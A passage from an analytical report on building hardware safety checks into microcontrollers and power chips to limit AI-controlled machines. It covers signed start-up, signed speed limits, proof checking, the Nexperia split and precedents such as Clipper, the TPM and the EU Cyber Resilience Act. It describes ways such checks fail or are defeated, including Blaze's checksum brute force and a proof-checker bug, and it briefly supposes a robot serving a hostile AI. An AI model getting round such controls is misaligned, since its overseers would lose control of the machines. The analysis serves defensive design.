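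The Chinese plants stopped following the Dutch managers' instructions, even though the court had sided with the managers and an independent administrator held nearly all the votes. On November 5, in another *Update on company developments* (2025), Nexperia accused its Chinese entities of taking the company seals, which authorise documents in China, and of telling customers to pay into unauthorised bank accounts. It said it could no longer oversee production in Dongguan or guarantee the authenticity and quality of anything the plant had delivered since October 13. A week earlier, it had announced that it had stopped sending wafers there because the plant refused to pay for them.

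The two sides also separated their computer systems. Nexperia (2026) wrote that the Chinese management had moved more than 100 computers and other devices needed for production onto another network. The Chinese management said that it could not resume production because headquarters had cut its access, which Nexperia denied.

Carmakers bore much of the cost. Honda stopped production in late October at its plant in Celaya, Mexico, which can build about 200,000 vehicles a year. According to SemiMedia, Honda estimated that chip shortages would reduce its operating profit by about 150 billion yen (roughly $1 billion) in the year to March 2026, and its North American sales by about 110,000 vehicles. Bloomberg's *Honda Cuts Outlook on Global Chip Shortage, Gloomy EV Demand* (2025) reported a cut of the same size in Honda's profit forecast. Honda also lowered its worldwide sales forecast by 280,000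 vehicles, partly because of weak demand in Asia.

The European carmakers' association warned that stocks were running down quickly, according to EUROMETAL's *Critical chip shortage worsens, production stoppages expected*. Volvo and Volkswagen warned of imminent factory closures, and European carmakers had no workaround until January 2026, as Lawfare reported.

The governments backed down fairly quickly. After a trade deal between the United States and China, the US government suspended its ownership rule for a year, and China exempted exports for civilian use. The Dutch minister suspended the order on November 19, 2025. *When the chips are down*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, had warned that the intervention risked causing the very shortage it was meant to prevent. The warning proved largely correct, although the US rule may have contributed to the shortage.

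#### Two supply chains

The court's measures remained in force, and the company remained split. In a 2026 ruling, *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the split had severely disrupted the production chain. Each side has since been replacing the production steps it lost.

The Chinese unit had packaging plants but no European wafers. It began looking for other suppliers in late 2025, brought in Chinese manufacturers by the end of March 2026 and started early production on their wafers in July and August. DIGITIMES's *Nexperia China rebuilds 12-inch local supply chain after 330 days* (2026) reported in August that the unit had complete Chinese supply chains for power transistors and logic chips. The 330 days seem to be counted from the Dutch order, and the rebuilding took about 300 days from Nexperia's announcement that it had stopped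 supplying the wafers. Some of the new parts are cheaper because the Chinese fabs use larger wafers, each of which yields more than twice as many chips.

The Dutch side had wafers but had lost its largest packaging plant. It has been adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and with outside manufacturers, but in November 2026 it still could not meet demand, according to CFi.CN's *Nexperia CEO称与中国业务复合仍有希望* (2026). Its revenue without China was $389 million in the third quarter, up 9.3% on the previous quarter. TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026) reports that interim chief executive Stefan Tilger said the Dutch business had gained from customers who want a supply chain independent of China.

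Chinese and Dutch courts have issued opposing orders in the dispute. A court in Dongguan froze about 2.1 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and a sister company in August 2026. On November 11, the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China and stop obstructing Nexperia's business. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the fines could reach €300 million. Wingtech intends to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026).

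The split may become permanent. The officials whom the court appointed to run Nexperia are looking for investors. Wingtech says they proposed that it keep the Chinese companies while outsiders took control of the rest, but the officials deny that they are currently seeking to divide the business. Nexperia has already removed five Chinese subsidiaries from its accounts as of October 1, 2025, which contributed to one-off losses of $1.18 billion. Headquarters cannot get financial information from those subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026).

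### What a safety circuit would have faced

CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic relations, concludes from the dispute that power lies with whoever can shut off production, and that China can. China did have that power, but the Dutch side had some too, since it withheld wafers that its opponents needed most of a year to replace. Each side could stop the other's production, but neither could make the other produce what it wanted. That is a problem for a safety rule, which requires plants to keep producing in a particular way.

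If Nexperia's wafers had contained a safety circuit, the Dongguan plant could have withheld the chips, but it would have had no practical way to remove the circuit from wafers made in Hamburg. The protection would have ended when the plant switched to Chinese wafers, because the Dutch headquarters had no say over what was on them. A Dutch court has granted Nexperia an injunction that protects its intellectual property in the European Union, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). Such an order might help keep unapproved copies out of European machines, but not out of machines built and used in China.

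Microcontrollers would be harder to replace than Nexperia's parts because a microcontroller runs software written for its particular processor and circuits. A power transistor can be swapped for almost any other with the same size and electrical ratings. A breakaway plant would probably need more than a year to develop a substitute microcontroller, unless it already had the layout and masks.

Unlike Nexperia, the six companies have no Chinese parent, so their local managers would have less reason to defy headquarters. This would not protect them from an export ban. The Chinese order applied to plants because they were in China, and it covered Nexperia's subcontractors as well as its own sites.

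A company could better protect a safety circuit by making the wafers and loading the keys only in countries that support the rule, and using plants elsewhere just for packaging. A hostile government could then interrupt supply but could not easily change what the chips do. STMicroelectronics' arrangement with Hua Hong goes in the opposite direction, and there are commercial reasons for that. CSIS reports that Chinese buyers are turning to domestically made chips, partly because of government mandates. A company that moved wafer production out of China to protect the circuit could lose those buyers to Chinese chip makers that would not include the circuit.

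## What verification circuitry in a microcontroller or power chip could do

The premise about cost holds only for simple checks. An ordinary microcontroller can check a signature on its program, and a few hundred extra logic gates can keep a motor below a fixed speed. Checking a mathematical proof about the program is much harder in a few kilobytes of working memory, although a larger computer can do most of that work. A more serious problem is that none of these checks detects what the machine around the chip is doing to people.

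### Signed programs

The simplest check happens when the chip starts. Whoever approves the program computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the whole program, and signs it with a private key. A small start-up program that nobody can rewrite recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. It starts the main program only if the signature matches the hash. This stops the chip from running a program that the signer never approved, including an altered copy of an approved one.

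The signed message needs to contain more than the hash. *Quantum-Resistant Security for Software Updates on Low-power Networked Embedded Devices* (Banegas, Zandberg and colleagues, 2021) describes a standard for signed updates on small devices. The message identifies the device the program is for and includes a number that rises with every update, so an attacker can't reinstall an old program with a known flaw. The message takes 419 bytes, and a conventional signature adds 64.

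The software company wolfSSL measured how much memory signature checking takes on an inexpensive NXP microcontroller with no special security hardware. The chip has 128 kilobytes of program memory, as much as the power tool's microcontroller can have, but only 16 kilobytes of working memory. According to wolfSSL's *wolfBoot Now Supports the NXP Kinetis KL26 with Post-Quantum LMS Signatures*, a start-up program that checks conventional signatures takes 24.3 kilobytes, or 19%, of the program memory and at most 7.7 kilobytes of working memory, which the motor program can reuse afterwards.

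Motors can stay in use for decades, and within that time a large quantum computer might be able to forge conventional signatures. wolfSSL also tested LMS, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and found that it needed less memory (14.9 kilobytes for the program and 5.7 kilobytes to run it). But LMS signatures are much longer (1,776 bytes), and each private key can sign only 1,048,576 times. That limit is high enough for approving programs, but an authority that signed individual commands for a large fleet of machines would soon reach it.

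Banegas and colleagues timed five signature schemes on a microcontroller with a Cortex-M4, a common Arm processor. Ed25519 and ECDSA are conventional schemes, and the other three are designed to resist quantum computers.

| Scheme | Program memory (KB) | Time to check (ms) | Working memory to check (KB) | Signature (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519, compact version | 5.1 | 1,953 | 1.3 | 64 |
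| Ed25519, fast version | 13.9 | 40 | 1.9 | 64 |
| ECDSA | 6.5 | 313 | 1.0 | 64 |
| Falcon | 57.6 | 15 | 4.7 | 666 |
| Dilithium | 11.7 | 53 | 36.1 | 2,420 |
| LMS | 12.9 | 123 | 1.6 | 4,756 |

The LMS signature is longer here than in wolfSSL's test because the settings differ. The program sizes include code for creating signatures, which a chip that only checks signatures could leave out. Without that code, Falcon took 11.1 kilobytes on a GigaDevice microcontroller. The same chip checked an Ed25519 signature in 41 milliseconds, so the technology is available to the Chinese makers too.

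Dilithium needs more working memory than the 32 kilobytes on the GigaDevice chip. One way around this is to store part of the calculation in program memory. Bos, Carlson and colleagues (2022) also wrote a low-memory version for a processor used in vehicles.

Signed start-up is practical on a microcontroller of the size used in power tools, even without new circuitry. The chip company would have to add a public key and a start-up program that the customer cannot replace. However, a faulty program with a valid signature will still start.

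### Signed commands

A robot arm running an approved program can still receive a dangerous command. To prevent this, the chip could also require a signature on each command. The sender would sign a short message containing the command, the machine's identity and a number that has not been used before. The chip would check all three before acting, so that nobody could record a valid command and send it again.

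Carmakers use a system like this to switch on features remotely. In the version described in a set of conference slides (Gonzalez, 2021), the car's security module stores a hash of the carmaker's public key. When a message arrives, the module checks the key against the hash, checks the signature and records the new feature in secure memory. *Verifying Post-Quantum Signatures in 8 kB of RAM* (Gonzalez, Hülsing and colleagues, 2021) assumes 8 kilobytes of working memory and another 8 for code, which it describes as a widely deployed setup in cars. Most of the quantum-resistant schemes it considers do not fit in that space without modification.

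A driver can wait a second for a car feature to switch on, but motor control is much faster. The power tool's transistors switch 20,000 times a second, or once every 50 microseconds, so a 40-millisecond signature check would take as long as 800 cycles. Even a remote control that sends 50 commands a second allows only 20 milliseconds for each, half the time the check takes.

A practical design would therefore check one signature at the start of a flight or a shift, and use it to set up a temporary secret key between the sender and the machine. The sender would then use that key to compute a short code for each command, which takes much less computing than a signature. But anyone who obtained the temporary key could send any command until the key expired.

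A chip can also produce evidence of what it has done. *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (2019) adds a circuit to the MSP430, a small microcontroller from Texas Instruments. The circuit monitors whether a chosen piece of code runs from start to finish and whether anything alters the code or its output. The chip then computes a token that a distant computer can check. The design used 9 extra bytes of working memory and did not slow the program. Computing a token that covered the whole 8-kilobyte program memory took about 900 milliseconds on an 8-megahertz chip. A token doesn't block anything by itself, but an authority could demand one before issuing the next permission.

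### Fixed limits and a signed speed limit

The simplest check needs no cryptography while the machine is running. A register holds a limit, and a comparator circuit turns off the motor's outputs if a measured value exceeds that limit. This takes perhaps a few hundred logic gates and responds within a few clock cycles, which is well under a microsecond at 80 megahertz. The chip can require a valid signature to set the limit.

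For example, the power tool's controller turns the motor by stepping through six patterns of current in the windings. If the rotor has four pairs of magnetic poles, the sequence repeats four times per turn, which makes 24 steps. At 6,000 turns a minute, the motor makes 2,400 steps a second, or one every 417 microseconds. A speed limit of 6,000 turns a minute is therefore the same as a rule that steps must come at least 417 microseconds apart.

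1. An approving body signs a message that contains the figure of 417 microseconds, the identity of the machine and a version number.
2. When the tool starts, the microcontroller checks the message, which takes about 40 milliseconds with the fast version of Ed25519.
3. The microcontroller copies the figure into a register that then locks until the next start.
4. A timer circuit measures the gap between steps and turns off all six outputs if a gap is too short.
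5. The gate driver no longer receives a signal to switch anything on, so the transistors stay off and the motor slows down.

The slow part happens once, and the timer then works on every step. The timer sits between the motor program and the motor, so it works no matter who wrote the program or whether an AI system is changing its instructions from moment to moment.

Current limits work in a similar way. To hold the 18-volt tool to 200 watts, the circuit would cut the power at about 11 amps. Position limits are harder to enforce because the chip needs a sensor and a reliable starting point to work out where a robot arm or drone is.

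Even the speed limit has to be set for a particular machine. The same 417 microseconds would allow 12,000 turns a minute in a motor with two pairs of poles, and the speed of a wheel or blade also depends on the gears. Whoever signs the limit has to know these details, and the chip company usually doesn't, because it sells the same microcontroller for many kinds of product.

### What power chips could check

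A bare power transistor cannot check anything because it has no memory to hold a key and no logic to compare two numbers. It has three terminals, and the voltage on one of them, the gate, determines whether current flows between the other two. Twelve volts from an unapproved gate driver has the same effect as twelve volts from an approved one. A manufacturer could put a second chip with some logic into the same package, but that would be a different and more expensive part, and builders could still buy plain transistors.

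A gate driver is a better candidate because it already has a power supply, some logic and a way to shut down. The driver in the power tool receives all six signals, so it could contain the timer from the speed-limit example, though it would first have to filter out the switching that happens 20,000 times a second. A driver that handles one pair of transistors receives only a third of the pattern, but it could still measure how often that third repeats.

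Checking the signature on the limit is harder because it takes several kilobytes of program and working memory, which a simple gate driver does not have. Manufacturing processes designed for high voltages also tend to use more space for each logic gate.

A cheaper arrangement would leave the signature check to the microcontroller. The gate driver would store a secret key and regularly send the microcontroller a random challenge. Only a microcontroller with the same key, and therefore with the required checks, could answer correctly. Without a correct answer, the driver would hold the transistors off. This would stop a builder from swapping in an ordinary microcontroller, but every driver would need a microcontroller with a matching key, which would inconvenience builders, who are used to combining parts freely.

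Power-management chips range from basic voltage regulators, which have little more logic than a gate driver, to battery-monitoring chips, which often contain a small processor. Some battery-monitoring chips already answer an authentication challenge so that a device can reject a counterfeit battery. A chip of this kind measures the current for the whole machine, so it could enforce a signed limit on total power, but it could not distinguish a motor from a heater that draws the same current.

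### Checking proofs on a chip

All the signature checks depend on the signer's judgement. Necula's proof-carrying code is meant to remove that dependence. The receiving computer has a fixed safety rule. It works out from the new program a mathematical statement that, if true, guarantees that the program obeys the rule. The supplier sends a proof of that statement along with the program. The receiver checks that each line of the proof follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule of inference, and runs the program only if the proof is complete.

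#### How much memory a proof needs

A recent version runs on Linux, whose core, the kernel, lets users load small programs into it after a safety analysis. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program with 800 bytes of space. The program writes one record of length *u* and then a second into the remaining 800 − *u* bytes, so the total can never exceed 800. But the kernel's analysis treats the second record's starting point and length as unrelated numbers, each of which could be as high as 800. It calculates that the program might reach byte 1,600, so the kernel rejects it. The analysis does not use the fact that *u* + (800 − *u*) = 800, and the formal proof of this takes 33 steps and 852 bytes. A motor program that divided 800 watts between two motors could have the same problem.

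On a server, Keel checks most proofs in 12 to 13 microseconds. Memory use is a better guide to whether a microcontroller could do the same. The checker's peak working memory is 13 kilobytes for the median proof and 9.54 megabytes for the largest. The power tool's microcontroller would have enough working memory for the median proof, at least before the motor program started. The largest proof would need about 300 times as much as the microcontroller has.

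These proofs also settle fairly narrow questions. A proof that a saw blade never turns while the guard is open would have to cover every path through the motor program and would probably be much longer than 33 steps.

The checker that Tegmark and Omohundro cite, 300 lines of Python for the proof language Metamath, may not fit on a chip, because even a short program can need a lot of memory to run. A standard Python installation takes up many megabytes. An engineer could rewrite the checker in a more compact language, but the chip would also need at least the definitions and earlier theorems that a particular proof uses. Metamath had more than 23,000 theorems in 2023.

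AI systems can now do much of the supplier's work by finding very long formal proofs, but the chip still has to check them with little memory. A 10-megabyte proof is nearly 80 times the size of the power tool's program memory. The chip could receive the proof in pieces and discard each line once no later line depends on it, but this works only if the supplier arranges the proof so that the chip has to hold few lines at once.

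#### Errors in the checker

Proof checkers can contain errors too. While building Keel, Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the earlier Linux checker, a program of about 5,000 lines. In one set of tests, the earlier checker accepted 7.2% of proof steps without checking them. Another bug came from a rule that is correct for ordinary whole numbers but not for the fixed-size numbers in a computer. In 8 bits the largest positive number is 127, so 64 × 2 becomes −128. Using that rule, the researchers wrote a 13-step proof that the earlier checker would accept for any statement, true or false.

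Microcontrollers use fixed-size numbers too, so a checker for motor programs would be prone to the same kind of error. Keel avoids such errors with a machine-checked proof of its own code, but the two largest parts of that proof run to more than 65,000 lines. An update can replace a faulty checker in Linux, but if a chip company built the checker permanently into the silicon, the error would remain for the life of the machine.

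#### Moving the work off the chip

When engineers first got smart cards to check programs, the cards had even less memory than today's microcontrollers. A typical card in 2001 had 1 to 2 kilobytes of working memory. Before running a downloaded program, the card had to check that the program would not, for example, treat an ordinary number as a memory address and read another program's secrets. The standard check records the type of every value at every point that a branch in the program can reach, which takes more than 3 kilobytes for a moderately complex routine.

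In *Bytecode verification on Java smart cards*, Leroy (2002) solved this by having an ordinary computer rewrite the program first. After the rewriting, each storage slot holds only one type of value throughout a routine, and the stack for intermediate results is empty at every branch. The card then needs only one set of records, which fits in about 100 bytes. It doesn't have to trust the other computer, because it rejects any program without these two properties. The programs stayed almost the same size, and the checker took between 4.5 and 11 kilobytes of code, depending on the processor. Deville and Grimaud later put the whole check on the card, without outside help, in *Building an "impossible" verifier on a Java Card*.

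Leroy's check took about one second per kilobyte on a typical card processor, so checking a 128-kilobyte program would take about two minutes. A modern microcontroller would be much faster and would need to run the check only when it received a new program. The greater limitation is that the check covers only whether the program handles its data properly, so a program could pass and still run the saw with the guard open.

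The same approach might work for more useful rules if programmers wrote motor programs that were easy to check. For instance, a standard could require every motor command to go through one short routine. The chip would then need a proof about that routine and a simple check that no other code can reach the motor's outputs.

Another option is to finish all the proofs before the program reaches the chip. *From Rocq to Metal* (2026) describes a way to write firmware, the program stored in a device, in the proof assistant Rocq. The programmer proves the required properties on an ordinary computer, then compiles the program into a compact form for a secure chip. Each test program needed between 35 and 313 lines of proof, and several compiled to only 1.9 to 6.5 kilobytes. One also ran on a commercial device, the Ledger Flex. The work does not yet include timing measurements on the hardware. Motor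 control would need them because a late command can be as bad as a wrong one.

A certification body would check the proof on a large computer and sign the program, so the chip would only have to check the signature. This again requires trusting a signer, but less so, because if the supplier published the program and its proof, anyone could repeat the check and expose a certification body that had approved an unproved program. For microcontrollers with around 128 kilobytes of memory, this seems the most realistic way to get the benefits of formal proof.

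### Zero-knowledge proofs

Few companies would want to publish their motor programs, but a company could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its secret program obeys a public rule. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. The company turns the rule into a large system of equations that has a solution only if the program complies. It then uses the program to find the solution and computes a short proof that it has one. The receiver checks the proof with a verification key specific to the rule.

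Zero-knowledge proofs can be short even when the reasoning behind them is long. *Bringing data minimization to digital wallets at scale with general-purpose zero-knowledge proofs* (2023), a paper on digital identity documents, reports proofs of a few hundred bytes. The faster of two programs checked them in about 3 milliseconds, regardless of what they proved. In principle, a large computer could check a formal proof of many megabytes and produce a zero-knowledge proof that every line was correct. The microcontroller would check only the short proof, and nobody would have to trust a certification body.

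Verification would take much longer than those 3 milliseconds on a microcontroller. A chip 100 to 500 times slower at this arithmetic would need 0.3 to 1.5 seconds, which would be acceptable at start-up but not for individual commands. Creating the proofs is also slow. In the same work, a Raspberry Pi, a small computer far more powerful than a motor controller, took around 30 seconds to prove knowledge of a single signature.

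The verification key can also be too large. *zkSTAR* (2025) applies zero-knowledge proofs to data from industrial control systems. The proof of one statement takes only 39 kilobytes, but the key needed to check it takes about 3.9 megabytes, 30 times the power tool's program memory. The key needed to create the proof is about 16 gigabytes.

Much simpler zero-knowledge protocols have run on small chips for years. *Elliptic Curve Based Zero Knowledge Proofs* (2011) tested several on an MSP430 microcontroller and concluded that those with many rounds of messages were unsuitable for such limited devices. These protocols can show that a device holds a secret key, but not that its program is safe.

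### The cost on cheap and very cheap chips

Most of these measurements cover memory and time but not chip area, which largely determines what a circuit costs to make. For a rough conversion, suppose that finished silicon from an old process costs 2.5 US cents per square millimetre, that a square millimetre holds 200,000 logic gates, and that each bit of working memory takes up 2 square micrometres. These are round figures for illustration, and real ones vary considerably between fabs.

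A dedicated circuit for checking signatures might need 20,000 gates, which would take up 0.1 square millimetres and cost about a quarter of a cent. That is 0.4% of 60 cents, the average price of a microcontroller at many global suppliers. Many such chips could avoid this cost by checking signatures in software, as wolfSSL did.

China Micro Semicon's chips sell for about 5 cents on average, so the same circuit would add 5% to the price. Software isn't a practical alternative, because chips this cheap often have just a few kilobytes of program memory and a few hundred bytes of working memory. wolfSSL's smaller start-up program would be larger than the entire motor program. Adding six kilobytes of working memory would cost another quarter of a cent, and the extra program memory would add to that. The maker would also have to load a key into every chip and test it, which takes time on expensive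 machines. The total could easily reach 10% of the price, and customers choose these chips because they are cheap.

Even a 5-cent chip could enforce a fixed limit with a 500-gate timer, which would cost less than a hundredth of a cent. But without a signature check, someone would have to set the limit permanently at the factory or trust the motor program to set it.

### Choosing a rule that a chip can apply

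A microcontroller works with voltages on its pins and numbers in its registers. These don't show whether a motor is turning a ventilation fan or a propeller, and a drone carrying medicine may produce the same signals as one carrying a weapon. A formal rule can refer only to these voltages and numbers, so "do not hurt anyone" has to become something like "stay below 6,000 turns a minute". The scheme therefore depends on how well such limits prevent harm.

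Wei Dai, who has a background in cryptography, raised a similar objection with Omohundro in an online discussion. Cryptographers have spent decades trying to prove that their systems are secure, but according to Dai, a proof often turns out to be wrong or to rely on a poor definition of security. He expects safety to be harder to define. One of his examples is a household robot that subtly begins to serve the interests of a hostile AI system. This failure is difficult to define without referring to the robot's goals, which are not stored in any register in a motor controller.

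Zac Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one method among several, but he declined to co-author a paper that promised guaranteed safety. He thinks safety is a property of a whole system, including the people and institutions around the machine. He asks what formal rule could stop a biology laboratory from causing a disaster without also stopping valuable research.

Goldhaber and Omohundro had suggested a much simpler problem, designing a mechanical lock that is provably impossible to pick. Hatfield-Dodds also offered to bet up to $10,000 against $1,000 that nobody would manage it by the end of 2026. A supporter of the approach accepted, but later put the chance of success below 10% because no suitable project had started. This suggests that people have little practical experience with proofs about physical objects, though it doesn't show that such a lock is impossible.

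Omohundro replies that a rule can set coarse limits instead of capturing everything people mean by safety. A formally verified gatekeeper between the AI system and the actuators (the parts that move the machine) can enforce those limits. It only has to keep the machine out of a region that people have marked as unsafe, which doesn't require understanding the AI system or predicting exactly what the machine will do.

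The signed speed limit is a gatekeeper of this kind, and industrial safety practice offers some support for it. When a person programs an industrial robot from inside its safety fence, the usual speed limit is 250 millimetres a second. A 10-kilogram part moving at 2 metres a second has 20 joules of kinetic energy, but at the limit it has about 0.3 joules. This makes a collision far less dangerous, whatever the robot's program commands.

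Coarse limits work well here because the harm depends on something the chip can measure. They are much less effective against harms that depend on purpose or surroundings. A speed limit on a drone reduces the damage from a crash but does not affect what the drone carries. Stricter limits could prevent more misuse but would also rule out more legitimate uses. In a discussion of self-driving cars, one sceptic argued that a gatekeeper would either restrict the car so much that it drove badly or allow actions that nobody could prove safe.

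A chip can only partly enforce a rule about where a drone may fly. It can compare the drone's reported position with a map of forbidden areas, but that position comes from a satellite receiver elsewhere in the machine. A proof that the drone stays out of those areas would therefore hold only if the receiver is correct. Tegmark and Omohundro list provably valid sensors among the problems that researchers still have to solve. The owner also has physical access to the drone, and no chip can withstand every form of tampering.

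Coarse limits would also require cooperation from device builders. A handful of chip companies could supply the registers, timers and signature checks, but someone who knows the motor, gears and purpose of each machine would have to choose the limits, and that knowledge is spread across thousands of builders.

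## What would make the established companies add the circuitry

Chip companies have added security circuits because large customers asked for them, an industry standard spread them, or a law made them useful. Enforcing safety rules in hardware would require companies to go further and equip nearly every chip with a circuit that sometimes blocks the owner's commands on behalf of an outside authority.

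No precedent combined wide adoption with control by an outside authority. Carmakers got circuits that can work against a car's owner, but the carmakers control the cryptographic keys. The security chip in PCs spread to most machines, but it doesn't block anything by itself. The Clipper chip of the 1990s served an outside authority, the US government, but few people bought it.

### Carmakers as customers

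In 2004 Audi, BMW, Daimler, Porsche and Volkswagen formed a group to develop common standards. The group published requirements for a security module in 2006, according to *Hersteller Initiative Software (HIS) Security Hardware Extension (SHE)*, a guide from the car-security company PlaxidityX. The security firm escrypt worked with Audi, BMW and chip makers such as Freescale to develop the requirements into the Secure Hardware Extension (SHE), an open specification released in April 2009. In November 2011, about five years after the group published its requirements, Infineon (2011) announced three microcontrollers with SHE and said it was ahead of its rivals in meeting the carmakers' wish.

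SHE is a small addition to a microcontroller. *Specification of Secure Hardware Extensions*, in the 2021 edition from the car industry's software partnership, AUTOSAR, describes three parts: protected memory for keys, an encryption circuit, and logic that connects them to the processor. When the chip starts, SHE uses a secret key to compute a short code from the first part of the program and compares it with a stored code. It must be able to check at least 32 kilobytes, which would be a quarter of the program memory in the power tool's microcontroller, in under 10 milliseconds.

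If the codes differ, SHE sets a warning flag and locks certain keys, but the program can still run unless an optional mode prevents it from starting. Until someone loads a start-up key, the microcontroller behaves as if SHE were absent.

Even so, the circuit can work against a car's owner. Infineon advertised its chips as protection against tuning, which means changing the engine software to get more power, and said they would help carmakers guard against liability claims. A safety circuit could block unapproved programs in much the same way. But carmakers wanted tuning blocked, and they decide which software counts as original. A key held by an outside authority would take some of that control away from them.

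SHE uses the same secret key to create a code and to check it, and its specification doesn't require protection against someone who opens the chip. If an authority put the same secret key in every machine, a person who extracted it from one chip could approve programs for all the machines. To prevent this, the authority would need a different key for each chip or a larger circuit that checks public-key signatures.

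EVITA, a research project that the European Union co-funded from July 2008 to December 2011, designed such circuits. BMW, Bosch, Continental, Infineon and Fujitsu took part. EVITA's *Project summary* (2013) describes three sizes of module:

- The full module creates and checks signatures in hardware. It is for cars that exchange messages with other cars, which may have to process several thousand signatures a second.
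- The medium module has no signature hardware but can do the same work slowly in software. It protects communication between the computers inside a car.
- The light module is for sensors and actuators, where cost matters most. It can check only codes made with a shared secret key.

The part closest to the physical movement therefore gets the weakest module. A safety scheme could work within that limit if a larger module checked the authority's signature and passed the command on using a shared key. EVITA built prototypes and published its specifications so that other chip makers could start development, but it left deployment on public roads to others.

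The modules spread gradually over the 20 years after the carmakers' first requirements. *Security in Automotive Networks* (2017) noted that car microcontrollers with compatible modules often cost only slightly more than those without. By 2026 the modules were standard in many production control units, according to *Automotive HSMs* (Medam and Bruce, 2026).

Regulation helped towards the end. UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers to run a cybersecurity process. In participating markets, it has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. It prescribes no specific hardware, but carmakers must document their suppliers' compliance, according to the trade magazine Electronic Design. Chip companies turned this into a selling point. In Electropages' *Cybersecurity requirements for automotive MCUs* (2024), an Infineon manager promises that one family of microcontrollers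 will significantly reduce carmakers' compliance work.

This route depends on a few large buyers wanting the same thing. NXP points out that customers usually choose a chip after its development has ended, when a special requirement may be impossible or too expensive to add, so it would prefer common requirements. Five carmakers could write those together years in advance, but this would be hard for thousands of builders of mowers, pumps and small drones. Few of those builders would want a chip that can override their software.

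### The Trusted Platform Module

In 1999 Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft founded an alliance to standardise security hardware for PCs. Its main product, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), is a small chip that stores keys and records what software the PC starts.

Before the PC runs each start-up program, it computes the program's hash and sends it to the TPM. The TPM combines the hash with the value it already holds and hashes the result, so the final value depends on every program and on their order. Software can't set this value back without restarting the PC. The TPM can then withhold a key, such as the one that unlocks an encrypted disk, unless the value is the expected one.

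Business laptops were the first to include a TPM. Microsoft began to require TPM 2.0 in new Windows 10 PCs in July 2016 and required it for Windows 11 in October 2021, which was 22 years after the alliance began.

The TPM can withhold a key, but it doesn't stop the PC from running other software. The Windows installer rejects PCs without the module, but they can still run Linux. Microsoft initially published a way to install Windows 11 on PCs with an older TPM. Critics such as the programmer Richard Stallman warned in the early 2000s that this kind of hardware would let companies decide what people could run on their own computers. Partly in response, the alliance's successor stressed that owners could choose whether to use the module.

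A standard can therefore put hardware in place years before one powerful company further along the supply chain makes it compulsory. Motor controllers have no equivalent of Windows, since each device builder writes or buys its own program. An insurer or a drone traffic service could accept only machines with a safety circuit, but this would affect only people who need the insurance or the traffic service.

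### The Clipper chip

The White House announced the Clipper chip in April 1993. It encrypted telephone calls with a method designed by the National Security Agency and let the police listen with legal authorisation. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies each held half of it. For every call, the chip sent a 128-bit field containing the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key, along with an identity number and a 16-bit checksum. The receiving chip would not decrypt the call unless the checksum was valid.

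Clipper therefore enforced a government rule by blocking its owner's command. But its use was voluntary. The government adopted it as a standard in February 1994 and hoped its own purchases would create a market. In a Time/CNN poll that year, 80% of respondents opposed the chip. Buyers could get encryption software that gave the government no access, and foreign customers had little reason to buy a product to which the US government held the keys.

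The refusal could also be defeated. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could try random fields until one passed the check. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so at 38 milliseconds per attempt, success took about 42 minutes on average. The receiving chip then accepted the call, but the field was useless to the police. By 1996 the government had moved on to other proposals.

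A safety circuit would have a more popular purpose than wiretapping, but a voluntary one would have the same weakness in the market, because the buyer would pay for a chip that serves somebody else. Blaze's attack also shows the risk of building a short or hastily designed check into silicon.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, applies directly to microcontrollers. It covers hardware and software whose foreseeable use includes a data connection to a device or network. This includes components sold separately, and the law applies wherever the maker is based.

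The act sorts products by risk, and the category determines who checks them.

| Chip | Category | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller without security functions for other products | Default | The chip company |
| Microcontroller with security-related functions | Important, class I | The chip company if it fully applies an approved standard, otherwise an outside body |
| Tamper-resistant microcontroller | Important, class II | An outside body, or an EU certification scheme |
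| Secure element, such as the chip in a bank card | Critical | As for class II, unless the Commission makes an EU certificate compulsory |

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) defines the category in the second row. A chip in this category must offer functions such as encryption, authentication or secure key storage that aim to protect something beyond the chip, for example by checking software at start-up. Tamper-resistant chips differ in the level of attack they can withstand. A washing machine does not become a class I product because it contains a class I chip.

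Under this classification, a company that added signature checking to a plain microcontroller would probably move it from the default category into class I, where the assessment is stricter. That gives makers of 5-cent chips another reason to leave the circuit out.

#### Requirements and gaps

From December 11, 2027, companies may sell covered products in the EU only if the products meet the security requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act. Products must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities, come with secure default settings, control access and accept security updates, though each requirement applies only where the company's own risk assessment shows that it does. Device builders must also choose components carefully, so many will probably ask for chips with security functions. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, so a chip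 company with €10 billion in revenue could be fined up to €250 million.

The act requires products to protect commands and programs against changes "not authorised by the user", but it does not require any particular circuit, or require a machine to get an authority's permission before it moves. A safety circuit of the kind Tegmark and Omohundro propose would have to stop some actions that the user has authorised. The act also requires products to keep their essential functions available, which would count against a circuit that often blocked actions by mistake.

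The act excludes cars, medical devices, certified aviation products, marine equipment and products made only for defence. Cars have their own rules, but the defence exemption would leave out military drones.

Extending the act to safety circuits would take new legislation. The Commission's delegated powers let it add product categories, normally with at least 12 months' notice, but not change the basic requirements. Individual EU countries can't add cybersecurity conditions for general sale, though they can set stricter ones for products bought or used for specific purposes, such as national security. The original act will fully apply more than five years after the Commission proposed it in September 2022.

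#### Progress by late 2026

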